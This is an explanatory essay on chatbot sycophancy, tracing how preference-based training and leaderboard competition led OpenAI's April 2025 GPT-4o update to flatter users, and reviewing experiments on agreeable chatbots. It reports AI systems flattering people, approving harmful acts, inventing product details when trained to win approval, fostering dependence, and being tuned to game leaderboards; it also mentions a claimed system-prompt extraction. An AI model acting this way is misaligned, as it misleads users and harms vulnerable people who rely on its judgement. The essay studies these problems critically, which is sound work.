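GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct how an update to GPT-4o went wrong.

In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI couldn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

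For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the reporters. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees.

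OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

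Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it explained more specifically that the update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the same mechanism as the halved signal in the worked example, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights.

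The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it and found an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Some of the flattery may therefore have come from an instruction that an employee wrote, which would also explain why on Sunday night OpenAI expected a new system prompt to help. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can push a model towards flattery, but the prompt's possible influence makes it hard to measure how far.

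OpenAI and the employees also disagree about what the company knew before the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers had felt the model was "slightly" off. According to the employees, the team had already identified excessive validation as the problem and was discussing it. If OpenAI is right, it mainly lacked a test for sycophancy, but a better test might not have changed the decision if, as the employees say, people who saw the problem were overruled because of a usage figure. In both accounts, the good reactions of test users decided the release.

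OpenAI's first remedy, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, seems sensible but may not be enough. Whether users return daily is already a longer-term measure than a click, and HH did well on it. A person who comes back every day for praise looks satisfied for as long as the habit lasts.

Test users liked HH but the public didn't, which is also odd. This may be because each test user saw only their own conversations and could take the praise as deserved. Once screenshots were circulating, everyone could see that the cereal cafe had been praised too. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the test sampled ordinary ones. The backlash showed that HH embarrassed the company, though a majority of users might still have chosen it. Experiments on what people prefer, discussed later, bear on that question.

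Going back to the previous version, GG, did not remove the problem. GG dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. The same update had changed both the model's abilities and its manner, so the company couldn't easily reverse one without the other.

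Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails in March, before HH's release, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Nobody knows how many of those crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented. HH was the default for only a few days, so users must have encountered a flattering ChatGPT mostly through other versions, until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

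OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### Millions of comparisons a day

HH won against other versions of ChatGPT, not directly against a rival's model, and a monopolist that wanted people to use its chatbot every day could have made the same mistake. The Wall Street Journal's reporting on OpenAI connects users' reactions to competition much more closely.

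In December 2025 Altman declared the "code red" that also delayed ChatGPT's adverts. In his memo to staff, he told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). These signals include one-click feedback from ordinary users, rather than assessments by professionals.

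The full article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces the method back to the original GPT-4o of May 2024. ChatGPT was showing people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Before the release, versions trained heavily this way had scored hardly any better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put one on Arena's public leaderboard under a false name, voters loved it. The training also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily active users.

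Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because they worked well. One person who had worked on the model described the method as teaching it to copy users' preferences and then "max out the score".

This account rests largely on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own. The thumbs signal that OpenAI blamed in May 2025 was added in the April update, while LUPO used side-by-side choices. If the Journal's sources are right, the April update went too far with an approach that had been making ChatGPT popular for a year. According to the Journal's account of internal tests, people came back more often to a model that was barely better at science or reasoning. They may have been responding to clearer explanations, a friendlier manner or flattery, and daily user counts don't distinguish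 between these.

The memo also contains the most direct link to a competitor. Google's Gemini 3 had just passed OpenAI on Arena's leaderboard, which led Altman to ask for more training on what users like. He gave being "at the top of things like LM arena" as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve. He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems so that ChatGPT can be warm without becoming overly agreeable. The memo is strong evidence of competitive pressure but weaker evidence about the tone of the models that followed.

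### Training models to win an audience

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but they can train small models to win approval and see what else changes. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They use the title phrase to mean competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour.

El and Zou set three tasks: selling products based on their Amazon descriptions, campaigning for real political candidates based on their biographies, and writing social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments, so that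 it could learn why a message had won.

Afterwards the trained models competed against the originals on 1,024 new examples per task, and GPT-4o checked their messages for problems. These are some of the results for the version with comments:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
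| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem that El and Zou examined, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch for a watch case, the original model didn't mention the material, but the trained model praised the case's soft and flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, at least 78 deaths became 80.

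El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, so they need some care. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is a large change, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is much less reliable, because it amounts to only three or four more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the third. El and Zou's summary also pairs this rise with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

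The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou then tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The persuasive gain evidently carries over from simulated customers to human ones. The test is weaker evidence about deception, because participants didn't have the product and couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone. They acknowledge that real audiences can have outside knowledge and punish fabrications. A chatbot's regular users can do this too, at least on subjects they understand.

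The experiment is an analogy for chatbot personality. It tested single messages, didn't measure flattery, and involved no competing companies, since each model learned from contests between its own drafts. It does add a controlled comparison to the GPT-4o episode. El and Zou trained the models only to win approval, and in several cases the training also produced dishonesty.

### A public target for every company

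Companies use A/B tests to compare versions of their own models, and they compete with one another for votes on public leaderboards. The most influential leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to give each model, instead of each answer, a score, and converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons. Very positive answers happen to beat neutral ones at the same rate.

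Arena's voters don't have to keep using the model they vote for. Someone who enjoys an enthusiastic answer on the site won't necessarily want the same enthusiasm every morning at work, and a vote on one answer can't measure irritation that builds up over weeks.

Meta is the best-known example of a company building a model for these voters. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted the fact that an "experimental chat version" had reached second place on the leaderboard. The model that people could download was different, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. More than 2,000 published comparisons showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons.

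Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, had mentioned the experimental version, but only in a clause about its score. Thirty places is a large difference, though many of the models on the list had similar scores. The experimental version may also have differed from the standard one in ways other than its manner.

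Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such tailoring was part of a wider pattern. They examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could try many variants on real voters and publish only the best score. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

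Singh and colleagues' first objection is that scores contain some luck, so the best of many will usually be too high. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. In a simulation, they estimated that choosing the best of ten variants adds about 100 points, although elsewhere they mention about 50 points for twenty.

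Arena replied that these simulated figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It also noted that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. Arena probably has the stronger argument about how much luck affects the scores.

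But the selection itself matters more for personality than luck does. Even if every score were accurate, a company that tries 27 variants and keeps the voters' favourite would tend to end up with the manner voters like best. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that helping models optimise for the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". They may be right about clarity or usefulness, but the worked example shows how a modest majority's taste for praise can become the default for everybody.

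Companies can also learn from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is judged by a language model rather than human voters. This fairly limits what the result shows about rankings, but the result still suggests that a company can get better at pleasing this kind of judge without getting much better at anything else.

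### Correcting for style

Arena has tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the leaderboard, introduced a correction for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The method adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula as extra terms. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length rather than to the models that write them. With this correction, Llama 4's experimental version dropped from second place to fifth.

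In a later analysis, Arena added emoji and emotional tone, using a Google model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer manner, rose. Voters preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to roast them. Neutral answers lost to every other category except mildly negative ones. Competition for votes may therefore discourage dull answers at least as much as it encourages praise, leaving room for edgy chatbots as well as gushing ones.

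These corrections can't remove flattery completely, because an answer can tell the applicant in a calm, neutral tone that a bad cover letter is ready to send. A correction for length can also take away credit that a model deserves, since, as Arena points out, longer answers may win partly because they explain more. And correcting a leaderboard has no effect on a company's private A/B tests, where users' uncorrected preferences still determine the result.

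### How the rankings work now

By 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. Arena also shares conversations from these tests to help companies improve their models. It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the public release. A company that launches a model on the site before general release must confirm that the version on the site and the released version are identical, a rule that addresses the confusion over Maverick.

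Arena keeps finding new biases in its users' votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. The second could mean that people get used to a model's manner within a single chat, or just that a model continues a conversation more smoothly when another from the same company began it.

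The site has moved partly away from asking people what they like. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, which uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. Flattery is unlikely to persuade people to download a file that doesn't work. In July it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena's *Product Changelog* also describes an October index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task, but these categories don't cover telling people that their work is better than it is.

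In July, Arena also added AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models it built from millions of its users' votes, so a version can be ranked without new votes. Companies that train against their own reward models now have a public ranking based on reward models as well. Any preference for praise in the old votes may carry over into the new scores.

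## Do users want flattery, and are companies supplying more of it?

A/B tests and leaderboard votes compare answers that differ in many ways, so a flattering model may win because it also explains things better. Researchers can instead run experiments that change only how agreeable a chatbot is. The two most important experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other. A team at Stanford found that people trusted a chatbot more, and were more eager to use it again, when it took their side. Two economists found that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering version of it.

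### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models from seven developers approved of things people had done or were planning to do.

| Material | Items | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
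| Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

One of the dishonest acts was copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. According to the study's headline figure, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, calculated as if people never approved of the harmful acts. On the advice requests alone, the models approved more than twice as often as people.

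The result for the Reddit posts can't separate sycophancy from poor judgement, because the test included no posts in which Reddit's readers had sided with the poster. In a preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts. A model answering at random would therefore side with the poster half the time. The advice requests are better evidence, though for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 answers took an explicit side and counted towards the result. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe an older generation of chatbots.

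The study also included three experiments on users, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit's readers had blamed the person but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

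| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposedly human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. The agreeable version still scored higher on every measure that a company might look at. Participants rated its answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. But when people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, only 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

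A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from AI, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The comparison group limits what these results show about demand. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather return to a chatbot that takes their side than to one that condemns them, so the difference of 0.61 points may be surprisingly small. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, and gave them no chance to come back a week later.

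### A more flattering version of an ordinary chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's values, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a small or a substantial amount. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

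The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%.

If agreement made people more extreme, the two groups of leaners would end up further apart than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by subtracting the change among people who leaned towards a lower choice from the change among people who leaned towards a higher one. They expressed both in standard deviations of the choices that people made alone:

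change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

People who leaned high and people who leaned low moved toward each other. Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and a conversation with the baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the gap to widen.

Moving away from an initial leaning isn't an improvement if the leaning was right. But on tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, probably because it mentioned enough facts and objections to outweigh its bias. With the more sycophantic version, the gap between the groups was about the same as with no chatbot. Flattery did no measurable harm compared with deciding alone, but it removed most of the influence a less flattering adviser would have had.

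After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot out of five and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower than the baseline for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. On average, about 65% of participants chose to keep their chatbot, and the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version than for the baseline. These differences are tiny, and the last is also statistically weak (p < 0.10).

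Half the experiment's conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and participants weren't told which. They chose to keep GPT-5.2 more than five percentage points more often. For a company that wanted people to return, a better model mattered several times as much as any gain or loss from the extra flattery.

### Why the results differ

Much of the contradiction arises because the studies tested different levels of agreement. The agreeable chatbot in the Science study approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the chatbot it was compared with was far more critical than any normal product. Conlon and Schwardmann started at roughly the commercial level and made the chatbot more flattering. People rejected both the condemning version and the extra-flattering one, as we would expect if they like about as much agreement as chatbots already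 supply.

Cheng and Lee later worked with Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) on *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which adds the missing neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's answers, and a second pass removed any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the large effects in the Science study may therefore have come from the critical chatbot pushing people towards an apology. The two studies used different measures, though, so this isn't a direct test of the earlier result.

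Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other two to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This is better evidence of demand than the Science study because everyone had tried the alternatives, although three short exchanges with each chatbot is a limited trial.

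Whether users want flattery probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may want to hear that they were right, but someone who earns a bonus for a correct tax calculation wants the correct figure. The participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were keener to consult a chatbot on complex tasks and those with right answers, and less keen on moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

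Politics is one such subject. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) covers three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) says that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, and that people rated those chatbots more highly. But the choice of comparison matters here too. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in that study had no effect on attitudes, and that only versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

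Batista and Griffiths found a case in which an ordinary chatbot was harmful. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot then supplied more examples.

Suppose someone thinks the narrow rule is 60% likely and the true, broader rule 40% likely. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which they think the narrow rule is ten times as likely as the broad one to produce. If the chatbot had chosen the example at random, the odds in favour of the narrow rule should rise from 1.5 to 15, or from 60% to 94%. But if the chatbot chose it because the person had just mentioned the narrow rule, it is no evidence for that rule. A rational person who doesn't know this will still become more confident. Batista and Griffiths prove that, over many people, such examples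 leave the average belief exactly where it started.

In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random sequences of even numbers found the rule. Only 5.9% of those using ordinary GPT-5.1 did, about the same as the 8.4% using a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. When the chatbot was instructed to make people feel clever, with no instructions about the examples, 11.8% found it. Its lavish praise evidently did no more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than flattering language did. People in the number game depended on the chatbot for all their new evidence, whereas someone planning their savings can benefit from the many other things the chatbot has learned.

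Users also disagree about flattery, which averages can't show. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted the chatbot to just answer. Some found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. But people who were isolated or coping with trauma often sought affirmation deliberately, and valued it. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to sycophancy, so their data can't show how common each view is among people who never post about it. The data does suggest that reducing flattery for everyone would please some customers and upset others, who might be the ones most attached to the product.

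### Liking and wanting

All these preferences were measured over minutes of use, but a company with subscribers cares about how people respond over months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, while a control group used no chatbot. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm.

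The sycophantic group felt more understood by their chatbot from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

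Both effects are small and are measured relative to the neutral chatbot. The lower satisfaction could therefore mean that flattery made friends seem less understanding, or that three weeks with a neutral adviser made them seem more so. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the first explanation, and a separate experiment with 592 people supports it. After a single sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further. This could help chatbot companies compete with users' friends, a source of competition that economists' models of the industry leave out.

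In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a different trait over four weeks. They varied how much a model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user, through jokes, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. A chatbot can do all that and still disagree with the user, so this trait is closer to a companion persona than to sycophancy.

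The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that corresponded to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it at different strengths. At +1 the chatbot was effusive, at 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The main trial assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and they talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

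At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the others at about the same rate. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. A company that tested these versions for a day would overestimate how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking ones a month later.

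Yet people became more attached to the chatbots they were enjoying less. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and people with an addiction can want more of something without liking it more. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness was about six points higher with relationship-seeking versions and rose faster. After four weeks, people who had used those versions were also nearly six points more interested in future AI companionship. A single session had no such effect a month later.

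About 23% of participants showed a worrying combination of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, they estimate one additional case for every 11 people. Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

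The evidence for attachment is weaker in what people did than in what they said. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Moderately friendly versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got many, so the friendly and distant groups didn't differ significantly overall. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The trial also required participants to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so it didn't show whether they would have come back on their own.

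*Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives some evidence on voluntary use, from 439 users of companion chatbots who answered a follow-up survey. Those who had used a chatbot more intensively at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using it. Seeing it as a companion, or confiding in it, didn't predict whether they kept using it. The study was observational, so heavy users may simply have been the people the product suited best.

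Of the longer trials, people felt increasingly understood in the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, but in the one by Kirk and colleagues this feeling declined over the month, and faster with friendlier chatbots. The results may differ because agreement about a personal problem feels like understanding each time, whereas a chatbot's stories about its own supposed life become tiresome. If so, companies that want lasting appeal have more to gain from sycophantic chatbots than from ones that pretend to be friends.

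In the four-week trial, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. That may be surprising, since a chatbot that knows someone can adapt to them.

### Is the supply increasing?

If competition pushed companies to flatter more and more, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this with 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They sent each model 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, and counted the arguments in the first reply to each message.

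All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). If there were no real trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about 14% of the time. Even if the trend is real and continues, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version.

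The test has some limitations. Every model received the experiment's own instructions, which asked for a friendly reply of about two sentences, so the results describe the underlying models better than the apps that people use. The test covered only first replies, and a model might give in later under pressure. About a quarter of replies contained no arguments for either side. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded these as an even split, which may have hidden some differences between models. Comparing models by release date can also miss a change to an existing product, such as the GPT-4o update.

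A flat trend could mean that companies aren't racing to flatter, because users don't reward extra flattery. It fits equally well with a race that has already ended because companies reached the level of flattery users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann mention this second possibility.

An example shows why their test of demand can't settle the matter. Suppose people are happiest when 65% of a chatbot's arguments support them, and their displeasure grows with the square of the distance from that point. A chatbot at 62%, like the baseline, has a displeasure score of 9. One at 77%, like the more sycophantic version, scores 144. An experiment that compares these two will find, correctly, that people don't want more flattery. But an even-handed chatbot, at 50%, would score 225 and be the least popular. A company that offered it would be under strong pressure to make it more agreeable. The trend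 wouldn't show that pressure, because every company would already have given in to it.

Telling the two explanations apart would require offering people an ordinary chatbot and a slightly less agreeable version of it. The closest test offered people a choice between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. It suggests that an even-handed product would lose users who want personal advice, though its sycophantic option was a chatbot specially instructed to be sycophantic rather than an ordinary one.

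Chatbots seem to be moving towards the level of relationship-seeking that users like best. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model behaved like their experimental chatbot at a strength of 0.28. People in the trial liked the version at 0.5 best and became most attached to it, while the version at 1 put them off. Companies therefore seemed able to make their chatbots somewhat more relationship-seeking before losing users.

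This is consistent with the flat trend in sycophancy, because a company can make a chatbot chattier and more personal without changing which arguments it offers. But "no race" is a poor description of everything companies were doing up to 2025. The cause can't be determined from either trend. Companies might have made models friendlier to compete for users, or they might have done so even without rivals because they all trained on similar ratings.

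### Differences between companies

Companies under the same pressure haven't all behaved the same way. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from five companies on six kinds of manipulative behaviour. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke these behaviours, and three AI models judged the answers.

Two of the categories relate to personality. "User retention" means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. "Sycophancy" here means being even slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user already believes. The averages below weight each company's models equally.

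| Company | Models | User retention, average (range) | Sycophancy, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 64% (41–84%) | 3% (1–4%) |
| Google | 3 | 84% (78–91%) | 12% (7–16%) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 80% (65–95%) | 15% (9–26%) |
| Meta | 1 | 97% | 24% |
| Mistral | 2 | 79% (65–93%) | 28% (23–32%) |

The prompts were deliberately provocative, so these are not rates for everyday conversations. The judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the companies whose models were tested. Kran and colleagues checked for favouritism and found some possible cases, such as Google's judge being lenient when Google's models promoted their own brand.

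Kran and colleagues suggest that the rates reflect each company's values and policies, because models from one company tend to score alike. That looks right for sycophancy, since all four of Anthropic's models scored lower than every other company's models. The explanation is less convincing for user retention, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% and Claude 3 Opus 84%, a wider gap than between most of the companies' averages.

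The ranking doesn't closely match the companies' sources of income either. Meta, which depends on advertising, had the highest rate of user retention, but that rate came from a single model, which anyone could download and run without Meta's adverts. Mistral, which had no large advertising business, scored worst for sycophancy.

The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the test did not include xAI, so it is weak evidence about the products of late 2026. It does show how much one company's models can vary. OpenAI's sycophancy rate was 26% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-4o, and its user retention rates for the same models were 95%, 65% and 84%.

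## How has ChatGPT's personality changed under pressure from users and rivals?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday manner about a dozen times between August 2025 and October 2026. Some changes made it warmer and harder to stop using, while others made it more reserved or less likely to prolong conversations. If competition pushes chatbots towards flattery, most of the changes should have been of the first kind, especially when a rival was gaining on ChatGPT. OpenAI has seldom mentioned rivals when explaining either kind in public, but it was franker in internal memos from 2025, according to press accounts.

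### GPT-5 and the people who missed GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The new model also pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

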